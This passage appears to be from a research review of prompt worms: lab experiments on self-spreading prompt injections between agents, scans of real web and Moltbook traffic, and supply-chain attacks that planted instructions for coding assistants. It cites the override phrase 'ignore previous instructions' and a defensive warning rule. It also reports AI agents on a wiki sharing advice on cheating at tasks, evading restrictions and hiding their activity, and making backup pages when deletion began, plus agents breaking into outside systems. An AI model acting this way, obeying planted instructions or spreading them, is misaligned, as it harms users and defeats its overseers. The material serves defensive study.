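Newer or more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these action viruses as Haiku. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 were immune. Even the first agent, which started with the virus in its SOUL.md, removed it and warned its partner.

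#### Why a warning worked here and not on AgentWorm

Adding a paragraph to SOUL.md to warn of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" almost stopped the infections. The team could not evolve a virus that got past the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

Written warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*. The strongest version, an instruction to treat outside content as data and never change the agent's own settings at a stranger's request, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. Attacks through skills still succeeded half the time. Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, its instructions and the warning were both among the model's own rules, and the model often followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

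The experiments used different models, so they do not show which kind of warning works better. They suggest that a warning works best before the worm reaches the agent's trusted files, and that a result from two models may not hold for others.

### The experiments side by side

For Papadopoulos and colleagues, the table covers the chains of paired agents. The success rate is for the viruses that demanded a specific action.

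| Experiment | Real software or replica | Models | Human steps after the start | Hops | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Purpose-built email assistant | ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro, LLaVA in the first version | None | More than one | About one new assistant per five messages, in one configuration |
| *AgentWorm* | Real OpenClaw code with a simulated chat service | Minimax-M2.5 for the chains, apparently | Researchers sent routine messages and restarted agents | Up to 5 | 74% to 96%, depending on the route |
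| Zha and Wang | Three real frameworks, unnamed | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 3 infected agents, so perhaps 2 hops | 100%, number of trials not given |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Simplified copy of OpenClaw | Mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | None | Up to 10 | About 50% |

The percentages are not comparable. Alice had three attempts to infect her victim, for example, while paired agents in the mind virus experiment had one session. None of the experiments tested GPT-5.6, the model on which Måløy's Word worm reportedly still worked, so they can't show whether that model would resist these attacks.

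### Whether "production-scale" means deployed

*AgentWorm* describes its target as a "production-scale" framework with more than 40,000 active instances, but the test used a few instances on one machine. The framework is also only one part of a deployed service, which includes the owner's settings, the chat platform, its moderators, and the other people and agents who use it.

The experiment is strong evidence about the code. The tested version of OpenClaw let an agent rewrite AGENTS.md and then loaded the altered file without checking who had changed it. Any installation of that version with the same settings would behave this way. Turning on OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which keeps such changes away from the real file, reduced infections to zero.

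The researchers therefore looked at settings files that people had published on GitHub. None of the 14 files from active deployments had the sandbox on, and neither did any of the 36 backups. This suggests that vulnerable settings are common, but 14 is a small sample. Even if it were random, nearly a quarter of all deployments could still have the sandbox on. The sample also isn't random, since careful owners may be less likely to publish their settings.

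The evidence is weaker for what happens between agents. Real channels carry unrelated messages, and a person may step in when one agent asks another to change its settings. According to *AgentWorm*, a real outbreak would probably be slower, with a lower success rate per hop.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested part of this difference. They built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and made the viruses spread through posts instead of private messages. The same evolutionary method failed to produce a successful virus. Agents trusted posts less, other posts competed for their attention, and an infected agent's own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. The team got moderate spread only with Gemini 3 Flash, by having an install script overwrite SOUL.md, which meant that ordinary code did much of the copying.

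The results carry over even less directly to hosted products such as Copilot and ChatGPT. Their makers choose the model, add filters that outsiders can't inspect, and can block an attack route for every customer at once. Many of these products also don't let strangers' agents start a conversation. Central control is weaker for self-hosted software like OpenClaw, and a worm could survive on machines whose owners are slow to update.

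A worm could still spread under real conditions with a low success rate. If success fell from 63% to 5% per contact, an infected agent would have to contact more than 20 new agents for R to exceed 1. An agent in a few busy channels might do that in a day, but one that talks only to its owner never would. The worm in *AgentWorm* survived every restart, so an infected agent could keep making those contacts until its owner inspected the file.

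## What monitoring of real traffic has found

In 2026, several companies and research groups examined real emails, web pages and posts to find out how often assistants meet an attacker's instructions in ordinary use. Laboratory tests can't show this, because researchers choose which attacks to launch. The groups found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems, many of them from website owners, advertisers and pranksters. None of the studies traced an instruction that copied itself from one victim to the next.

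### Companies that plant themselves in memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. Along with a request to summarize the page, the prompt may include an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. Microsoft described this practice in February 2026 and called it AI recommendation poisoning.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, one of which sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save. Many of the businesses could have used ready-made tools, such as the free code package CiteMET. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website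 more often.

The study counts attempts, and Microsoft gives no number of emails, clicks or saved memories, so the fifty wordings could have reached fifty people or millions. Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Because it runs Copilot, it could in principle have counted the promotional memories that Copilot saved, but it published no such count. Its warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" is therefore hard to evaluate.

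The user must also click and, with some assistants, press Enter. The prompt then reaches the model as the user's own request, so the study does not show that assistants obey strangers' text in emails or web pages. None of the prompts Microsoft quotes asked the assistant to pass them on. If a poisoned assistant recommended a company and its user forwarded the recommendation to a colleague, the colleague's assistant would read an advertisement without the instruction to remember it.

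The study shows that people outside research laboratories are trying to poison assistants' memories, and that attempting this takes little skill. Memory poisoning is a form of persistence, one of the six parts of a worm, and it is in commercial use.

### Hidden instructions on the web

An assistant can also find instructions on a web page it reads, without anyone clicking a special link. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

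Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about eight pages in a million. The team found another 3,312 through two services that index internet-connected machines. It then sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose, counting some in more than one category.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
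| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a website owner who tells a data-collecting program to return random numbers may see this instruction as self-defence. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites.

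None of the categories covers instructions to copy the text onward, though a few such instructions could be among the unclear cases, or the search phrases could have missed them. Just 54 templates account for 95% of all injections. Website owners reusing one another's text would explain this repetition better than a worm would. A worm should keep appearing on new pages, but of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

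Google searched several editions of the same archive, sorted the matches with Gemini and had people check the results. In April 2026 it reported a similar mixture of pranks, advertising, advice on how to summarise a page and attempts to keep AI agents away. One website was set up to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

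Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Forcepoint did a similar scan, and neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

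Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is more alarming. Unit 42 is the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such pages, and the report used the company's monitoring data. It concluded that attackers were using hidden instructions, and it described 12 cases, including attempts to make agents buy things or send money. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

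Unit 42 doesn't say how many injections these percentages describe. They would roughly fit a sample of 21, with six, three and two cases, but they would also fit a much larger one. Unit 42 rated severity by what whoever wrote the text apparently wanted. A one-line instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no AI system that reads the page has one. The attack Unit 42 considered most novel was a scam page meant to fool an AI system that reviews advertisements, but it knew of no confirmed success against a system in use.

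Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they found worked. They gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed the instruction 8% of the time when they received plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

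If assistants obeyed a worm 1.6% of the time, R in the earlier example of a firm would be about 0.13 instead of 1.6. But most of these texts were simple and probably untested, whereas Radware kept rewording its email until it worked. The low rate is therefore better evidence about the injections now on the web than about what a determined attacker could achieve. The test also covered only models writing summaries, not agents with tools.

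The public web is an unlikely place to find a prompt worm, because most assistants that read a web page cannot edit another one and so have nowhere to put a copy. Forums where agents post are an exception.

### Moltbook and the 2.6% figure

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated in their experiments, opened on 28 January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw and check the site about every half hour. A worm could infect them through the strangers' posts they read and spread through the posts they publish.

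*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) counted 506 Moltbook posts, or 2.6% of its sample, with "embedded instructions designed to manipulate AI agents that read the content". Riegler and Gautam, who work at the Simula research institute in Oslo, collected 19,802 posts from the site's first three days or so, about 45% of the site's reported total at the time. News stories and policy papers that cite the 2.6% figure often say that these posts contained hidden injections, but the report's definition doesn't require the instructions to be hidden. Riegler and Gautam don't explain how they identified the 506 posts or whether anyone checked them by hand.

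One account published 60 of the 506 posts, and 59 of those were duplicates. They asked agents to upvote the post and follow an account. An agent that obeyed might have helped more agents see the post, but would not have copied it. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did.

Two later studies show how much the share depends on the definition. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs used a language model to classify posts from the site's first 17 days. The model put 18.28% of them in a broad harmful category, but most of those were only manipulative in tone, and 10a Labs warns that the manipulative label may catch too much. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a paper by a master's student, relied mainly on keyword searches and included marketing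 in its count.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions meant to manipulate agents | 2.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Explicitly malicious posts, including scams and credential theft | 1.5% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Injections, including marketing and attempts to change an agent's identity | 10.1% |

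Keane also reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier, smaller sample and attributes the difference to one very active account. But his counts for that sample, 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, give 8.8%, so if the counts are right, the rate did not drop between the two samples.

### Whether the Moltbook posts spread like a worm

Some secondary reports cite the 506 posts alongside claims about contagion. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* cites them while discussing prompts that spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes a cascade in which one injection spreads through the entire network, then cites the posts as evidence that the injection risk is real. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the count to illustrate a scenario in which agents carry an attack into unrelated organisations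 within hours.

A cascade of this kind is possible, but the count is not evidence that one happened. It shows that people or agents published the instructions, but not how many agents read, obeyed or reposted them. The abstract that Simula published with the report calls manipulation between agents "both effective and scalable", but the study did not measure agents' responses, so it can't show that the manipulation was effective. The 59 duplicates aren't evidence of a cascade either, because one account posted them all.

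Even a sudden flood of similar posts would not be enough to show that a worm was spreading. 10a Labs found two coordinated spam campaigns, one of which peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. It attributes both to people who used programs to post through agents' accounts.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* provides better evidence of what agents do with strangers' posts. Zenity published posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link, and in less than a week it logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 network addresses in more than 70 countries. In preliminary tests on Zenity's own agents, simple injections mostly failed. Posts worked better if they contained a story, an open question or a discussion of how agents are configured.

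Zenity's experiment shows that text on Moltbook can influence many agents at once. But opening an interesting link is a small request, and Zenity did not test whether the same agents would run a command or reveal a password. The number of agents is also uncertain, because several agents can share an address and one agent can use several addresses.

Zenity also found that other accounts republished variations of its posts, and gives three examples. This is the closest evidence in these studies to onward copying among strangers' agents. But Zenity reports no chain in which one agent's variation led another agent to open the link, and it stresses that people can easily dictate what an agent posts. The variations could be an early stage of a worm's spread, or someone who liked the idea could have had them posted.

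Other tests give some reason to doubt that agents would readily pass on an attack. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused to broadcast a fake system message on a simulated Moltbook and ignored instructions hidden in an image, though this is evidence from only one agent. The texts evolved by Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly failed to spread through posts. The researchers acknowledge that their small simulation may have discouraged reposting, because agents recognised the same few names and could see little point in telling them again. They still think a self-spreading idea would spread less easily on the real Moltbook, because its posts are much more varied.

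Moltbook suspended a Zenity account for posting the same text twice. A rule against duplicate posts could slow a worm that makes exact copies, if it applies across accounts. The rule was either absent or ineffective in the first days, when Riegler and Gautam found the 59 duplicates.

### What monitoring misses

The scans cover the places that are easiest to search, and a worm spreading between office assistants would probably be elsewhere. Khodayari and colleagues note that Common Crawl underrepresents content behind a login. A website can also show instructions to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that a flaw in Moltbook let outsiders edit existing posts, so a post could become malicious after a researcher had saved it.

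Microsoft's study covered email but examined only links that open an assistant, so it would have missed a message with instructions in its body and no such link. Måløy's Word worm would be even harder to find from outside, because its copies sit in a company's own documents. A scan of public pages would also miss an infection in files that people exchange privately, the route simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

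Searches can also miss a worm because of its wording. Microsoft's suggested searches look for English words such as "remember" and "trusted", and the web scans began with known phrases. A worm disguised as a software licence or a source-tracking rule, like those of Yeung and Måløy, might contain none of them. The wording can also change as a worm spreads. If each copy has an 80% chance of keeping the phrase that a scanner looks for, only about a third of copies will still have it after five hops, and about a tenth after ten.

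A worm whose instructions require exact copying avoids the losses from paraphrasing, but investigators can search for its unchanging text. The hardest worm to detect would change its wording while keeping its meaning, which Zha and Wang tried to achieve with their optimised texts.

The makers of hosted assistants have the most useful records, since their servers handle both what the model reads and what it writes. None of the studies above used such records to report how often assistants obeyed a stranger's instructions or copied them into a message. Outsiders can't tell whether the makers have searched their records and found nothing, or haven't searched. Agents that people run on their own machines may store records only on those machines, if they keep any. Even Copilot's audit logs, which now record changes to memory, may not identify the document that caused a change.

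The absence of a reported worm is therefore weak evidence that none has spread through private mail and documents. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Moltbook, where posts are public and several groups collected tens of thousands of them. But those groups were mostly counting harmful posts, and none describes a systematic search for instructions passing from one agent to another.

### What a search for a worm would have to record

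To recognise a worm, an investigator needs to follow a text through one assistant and into the next. For each assistant, the records would have to include:

- the text it read, including hidden text, with the source and time
- what it then wrote or saved, and where that went
- whether a person requested, edited or approved the result
- which other assistants read the result, and what each of them did
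- whether the same instructions had also reached those assistants by another route.

The last item distinguishes a worm from a mass mailing. Suppose a provider finds the same instructions in 300 mailboxes. If 100 of the copies came from assistants that had already read the instructions, rather than from the original sender, the provider has good reason to suspect a worm.

Records of assistants that ignored the text are also needed to estimate the chance of infection. The records would also give a rough value for R, the average number of assistants that each infected assistant goes on to infect. If the attacker's own emails infected 40 assistants, and those assistants infected ten more, R for that first round is 0.25. This would be a real worm, but it would soon die out, and in a simple count of malicious emails it would look almost the same as ordinary spam.

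A provider could search for long passages that appear both in what an assistant read and in what it later wrote. Many matches would be harmless, since assistants routinely quote earlier emails and reproduce legal disclaimers. Reviewers would need access to private correspondence to pick out the passages that give instructions to an AI system. Storing short codes computed from each passage would protect privacy better, but ordinary codes of this kind change completely when a single word changes, so they would miss reworded copies.

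If Copilot writes the infected email and Gemini reads it, Microsoft has a record of the copying and Google has a record of what happened next, so neither company could confirm from its own logs that the worm spread from one assistant to the other.

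## Reported attacks: has a worm been seen?

As of mid-November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a prompt worm in the wild. Real attackers have planted instructions for assistants, used assistants to search for passwords, and released worms that spread through developers' accounts. But in the attacks with confirmed victims, either the instructions didn't spread beyond the first assistant or ordinary program code copied the worm.

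### Planted instructions that went no further

In July 2025, someone got a malicious change into the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, and AWS released it to users. The added code would have started the assistant with its approvals turned off and prompted it to wipe the user's computer and cloud storage. According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the code from running, so no customer lost anything. Developers had installed the extension nearly a million times, but there are no confirmed victims. The attack was not a worm, because the prompt didn't tell the assistant to copy it and reached users through AWS's own release process.

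The attack on Cline, a coding agent, got further. The project used an AI model to sort issues filed on GitHub, and the model could run commands. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title, have the model leave malicious files in a cache that the release process also used, and steal the key for publishing Cline. On 17 February 2026, someone published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. The free-software developer Lemmer-Webber (2026) writes in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that this version installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines, and that the installed agents seem to have had no particular instructions. If the figure comes from npm's download counter, it also includes build servers and repeat downloads.

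In this case, a stranger's text instructions fooled one AI system, and thousands of people ended up with an agent they had not asked for. But the instructions had to work only once. The attacker published the package, and none of the new OpenClaw agents received those instructions.

In February 2026, the security company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on OpenClaw's public marketplace. Most came from one campaign, whose skills listed a supposed prerequisite that stole passwords once installed. The laboratory worm in *AgentWorm* spread best through skills, but these attackers uploaded every malicious skill themselves. The count does not show how many people installed one.

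A clearer case of indirect prompt injection came in October 2026. Forever Security's tests with planted instruction files began with a file it had found on a customer's machine. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the file was in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, and contained instructions for any agent that read it to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file got there but suspects a compromised website made the browser save it. The attack has one confirmed target, and the article describes no instruction to put the file anywhere else.

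In another October attack, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on the 29th, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, whether or not the developer used Claude. It collected details about the computer and tried to set up remote access, though programming errors probably prevented this on many machines. Cursor said about 5,000 systems were affected, as reported in *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). The extension did not copy itself, and the attack did not rely on a model following instructions.

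### Malware that used its victims' assistants

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, in an attack called s1ngularity. When a developer installed one, a script searched for passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it started the assistant with approvals switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Wiz found more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in the leaked data.

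The script could have searched the disk without an assistant, but an assistant can recognise a password file under an unusual name, so the attackers didn't have to predict where each developer kept passwords. The prompt came from a program already running on the victim's machine, so no assistant had mistaken a stranger's document for instructions from its user. The assistants helped with the theft but didn't help spread the malware, because the attackers published every copy themselves.

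### Worms that copy themselves as code

A month later, the first Shai-Hulud worm automated the publishing. It spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of shared code. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle that this kind of worm follows:

1. A developer or a build server installs an infected package, and a script in the package runs.
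2. The script searches the machine for keys that allow someone to publish on npm.
3. It uses those keys to publish infected versions of every package they cover.
4. Other people install those packages.

None of this requires a language model, because the copies are exact and the script does not have to deceive anyone once it has a key.

Xygeni's *Npm Worms, AI Attacks, and the New Supply Chain Threats* reports about 700 infected package versions in the first wave, in September 2025. SecurityWeek reports roughly 800 infected packages across that wave and a second one in November. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one package can have several infected versions. The November wave also reached Maven Central, a registry for Java code, because automated tools had mirrored infected npm packages there.

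Several related worms followed in 2026. One of them, Mini Shai-Hulud, got into the TanStack project in much the same way as the attack on Cline. As Akamai explains, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a misconfigured automatic check let that change leave malicious files in a cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved some legitimate work, and the release process picked up the files. Unlike the Cline attack, this one didn't need a model to follow instructions in an issue title, because the misconfigured check was enough to give the attackers access to the cache.

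Reports on these worms often give the infected packages' combined download counts, which can overstate how many malicious copies were downloaded. Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, reports that an August wave called ChainDrop infected 444 packages with two billion downloads a month. These are the packages' usual downloads, and most would have been of clean versions. The difference can be large, as when attackers compromised a package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for AI agents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, and researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after its release on 8 October. If downloads are spread evenly over the week, there would have been about 13 in that time.

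Project histories can also mislead. IronWorm, another worm that spreads through npm, came from a hijacked GitHub account that made 57 malicious changes to projects in nine organisations. Some of these changes listed Claude as the author and were backdated by as much as 13 years. Server logs showed that the hijacked account had made them, according to SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations*. An investigator who relied on the listed author could have concluded that an assistant was spreading the worm.

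### SANDWORM_MODE: a code worm that carried prompts

SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket disclosed in February 2026, is the best-documented case of a worm that also attacked assistants through text. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes an active campaign of at least 19 malicious npm packages. Many were named with misspellings of popular tools, including Claude Code, so that a developer might install one by a typo.

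The packages first stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. On a developer's own computer, they waited at least two days before continuing, probably so that the victim would not connect the later activity with the installation. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), the malware then searched the machine for code projects and for npm and GitHub keys. If the keys worked, it added a malicious package to the victim's projects and uploaded those projects, or published infected packages from the victim's account.

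The same stage added a malicious MCP server to the settings of any of several coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the server offered three harmless-looking tools. Each contained hidden instructions for the assistant to read the developer's login keys and save them in a local folder for the malware to collect.

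The malicious program would therefore deliver the malicious instructions to each new victim who had one of these assistants. If every assistant had ignored the instructions, the attackers would have lost one way of stealing keys, but the worm would have spread just as fast.

The malware also contained a component that would have asked DeepSeek Coder, a freely downloadable language model, to rename and rearrange parts of the code so that security software would not recognise it. The attackers had switched off this component and a routine that would have erased the victim's files, so Socket thought they were probably still testing the malware, SC Media reports. Socket also called the campaign active, which is compatible with testing because anyone could have installed the unfinished packages from the public registry.

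Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, analysed the packages for another security company and also found the malicious MCP server, so Socket is not the only source of evidence for what the malware could do. There is much less evidence about what it did to anyone. The figure of 19 is the number of packages, all of which npm has removed, not the number of infected developers. In July, CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) called the campaign unique among recent attacks in how it exploited the behaviour of coding assistants, which is a fair description of what it targeted but not of how it spread.

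### Worms that an assistant starts

On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma infected 57 npm packages and put itself directly into GitHub projects, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages, counted 121 affected repositories.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of the malicious changes, titled as a routine update. It added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth, a large program that steals passwords and keys. The five were settings files for tools such as Claude Code, Gemini's command-line version, Cursor and VS Code. These tools let a project specify a command to run automatically, for instance when a developer opens the folder or an agent starts a session. Most require the developer to confirm once that they trust the project, but SafeDep notes that developers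 click through the prompt without reading it.

SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes documentation that the worm's creators left in their toolkit. The documentation lists Claude's settings as one way for the worm to spread, along with npm packages, GitHub projects and several others, some of which the creators had not yet tested.

Miasma did spread with the help of AI coding assistants, but no model had to follow its instructions, so it fails the first test. The software around the model reads the settings file and runs the command in it, as any editor might. The command may never reach the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not protect against this.

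A similar worm, testmetest, came to light in October. JFrog, another security company, found it in 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, according to TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest*. The infected projects contained the same sorts of settings files, plus a rules file for Cursor, which gives the text of such files to its model. The rules file therefore probably worked only if the model followed a written instruction to start the program, as with Rehberger's AgentHopper. But the other files started the same program without relying on the model, so testmetest could have kept spreading even if Cursor's model had never followed the instruction.

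### Agents that gave instructions to other AI systems

Symantec put a decoy AI system online over the summer to attract attackers. An agent that Symantec calls Skynet soon found it while looking for AI systems that their owners had left open to strangers. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the agent used a jailbreak that presented password theft as routine programming. Its operators wanted the captured systems to steal data, mine cryptocurrency and help find more systems to capture. The decoy received Skynet's complete instructions, which allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

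Skynet may simply have been using exposed models as free computing power, though this looks a lot like a prompt passing from one AI system to the next. An agent that runs on a remote model has to send its full instructions with every request, so the decoy would have received Skynet's. In that case, the attacker's software would have made the copies. For Skynet to be a prompt worm, a captured model would have to send the instructions to a third system, and that system would have to obey them. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but Symantec does not say how many systems Skynet captured.

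In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity. On DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents, which had been using it as a message board since May. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which relays a report by Reuters, says the agents exchanged advice on how to cheat at their tasks, avoid OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup pages. One left a note directing readers to a page whose name began with ZZZ, which the administrator would reach last.

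On DseWiki, a public site, agents wrote text for other agents and kept copies of it available without anyone telling them to. That comes closer to meeting the second test than any of the attacks above. It fails the third, because the known readers were also OpenAI's agents, and no other company's or private user's assistant is known to have read a page and acted on it. The events on DseWiki involved only OpenAI's agents, though 极客公园 argues, perhaps rightly, that an infection could pass between agents of different companies wherever they exchange text. There is also no sign that the messages told each reader to make another copy.

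OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI, this happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared systems, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, calling it the most consequential hack since the Morris worm. The attack was not a prompt worm, though, because the agents broke in through software flaws and did not need an assistant at Hugging Face to obey a message and pass it on. The agents may have persuaded one another to join in, but all of them were OpenAI's agents taking part in its tests.

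### Claims that a worm has already appeared

Mycel Network, which scans code repositories for threats to AI agents, makes the most direct claim of a sighting in *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*. It reports a GitHub project that describes itself as a way for coding agents to coordinate their work. One file instructs an agent that builds another agent system to copy the same instructions into the new system, up to a limit of three generations. The file also names a nonexistent Anthropic project as the parent project.

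If the quotation is accurate, someone has published a self-copying prompt where strangers' assistants could read it. Anyone could check this by looking at the file. Publishing the prompt would be only the first step, though, and Mycel Network names no developer whose agent obeyed the file and no second project that contains a copy. The repository had ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and one fork, a copy that a user makes deliberately. Neither is evidence that an assistant copied anything. No independent confirmation has appeared.

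Mycel Network also overstates the file's instructions. It writes that an agent will put them into all the code it generates from then on, but the sentence it quotes applies only when the agent creates prompts, settings or frameworks for another agent, which most developers rarely ask for. The limit of three generations is odd for an attack. It would fit better with an enthusiast who wanted the protocol to spread a little, although that would not explain the false link to Anthropic. Mycel Network also has an interest in the finding, since its post recommends scanning for such instructions.

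Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, made a broader claim in October 2026. According to Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*, he wrote that "several breakout events over the past six months" had settled whether AI worms are plausible. The article does not identify the events, but it is about Anthropic's experiment with small models on household devices, so Inglis was probably thinking of worms that carry a model with them, or of agents that had escaped from tests. His claim was also about plausibility, which laboratory experiments can settle without a single case in the wild.

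Other specialists in the same article were less impressed. Jonas Guan, who worked on the Toronto prototype, said that Anthropic's version moves very slowly and that defenders can detect and block worms at several points. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the work "nifty stunt hacking". Later that month, in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, still described self-replicating models as something in the future. None of them was discussing prompt worms, so their doubts are no better evidence about prompt worms than Inglis's confidence is.

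On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a system it uses to attack its own models, had found prompt injections that copied themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The agents it attacked put the injected instructions into emails and files that they wrote. This is evidence that a major developer's models can copy such instructions, but the agents were working in a simulation, and OpenAI observed no effect outside it.

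### The three tests applied

The table shows how each case does on the three tests. A code worm can pass the third test, because its copies infect new victims, and still fail the other two.

| Case | Spread as text an assistant obeyed | Assistant made the copies | A copy took effect on another victim | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | No | No | No | No victims, according to AWS |
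| Nx | No | No | No | More than 1,000 GitHub tokens |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No | No | Yes | About 800 packages |
| SANDWORM_MODE | No | No | Not shown | 19 packages |
| Cline | One model obeyed, but the text did not spread | No | No | About 4,000 machines or downloads |
| OpenClaw skills | No | No | No | 341 skills |
| File in Downloads folder | No | No | No | One machine |
| Miasma | No | No | Probably | 121 repositories |
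| testmetest | Perhaps in part, through Cursor | No | Probably | 42 repositories, 11 owners |
| Skynet | Possibly | Not shown | Not shown | Unknown |
| DseWiki messages | Possibly | Yes, for some pages | No | More than 15,000 edits, OpenAI's agents only |
| Mycel Network's repository | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | One repository |

None of the worms with the most victims passes the second test. Only the DseWiki messages do, and they were not an attack on anyone's assistant.

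### How strong the absence is

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence against a large, destructive prompt worm, because it would be hard to keep quiet if thousands of companies had the same altered documents or strange emails. It is much weaker evidence against a small worm that died out after reaching a few mailboxes, because the victims might have seen only an odd paragraph at the end of a message.

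The evidence is probably best for public code, because security companies constantly inspect new packages and sometimes find a malicious one within minutes. But they look mainly for programs, and a prompt worm could be a few sentences in a README. Even a worm made of code can stay hidden on a public site. JFrog traced testmetest's activity back to July 2026, about three months before anyone described it. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, the worm's main files were so large that GitHub's search did not index them. JFrog's first search found 26 repositories in which those files looked almost empty, and SafeDep at first thought the worm was only in the attackers' own accounts.

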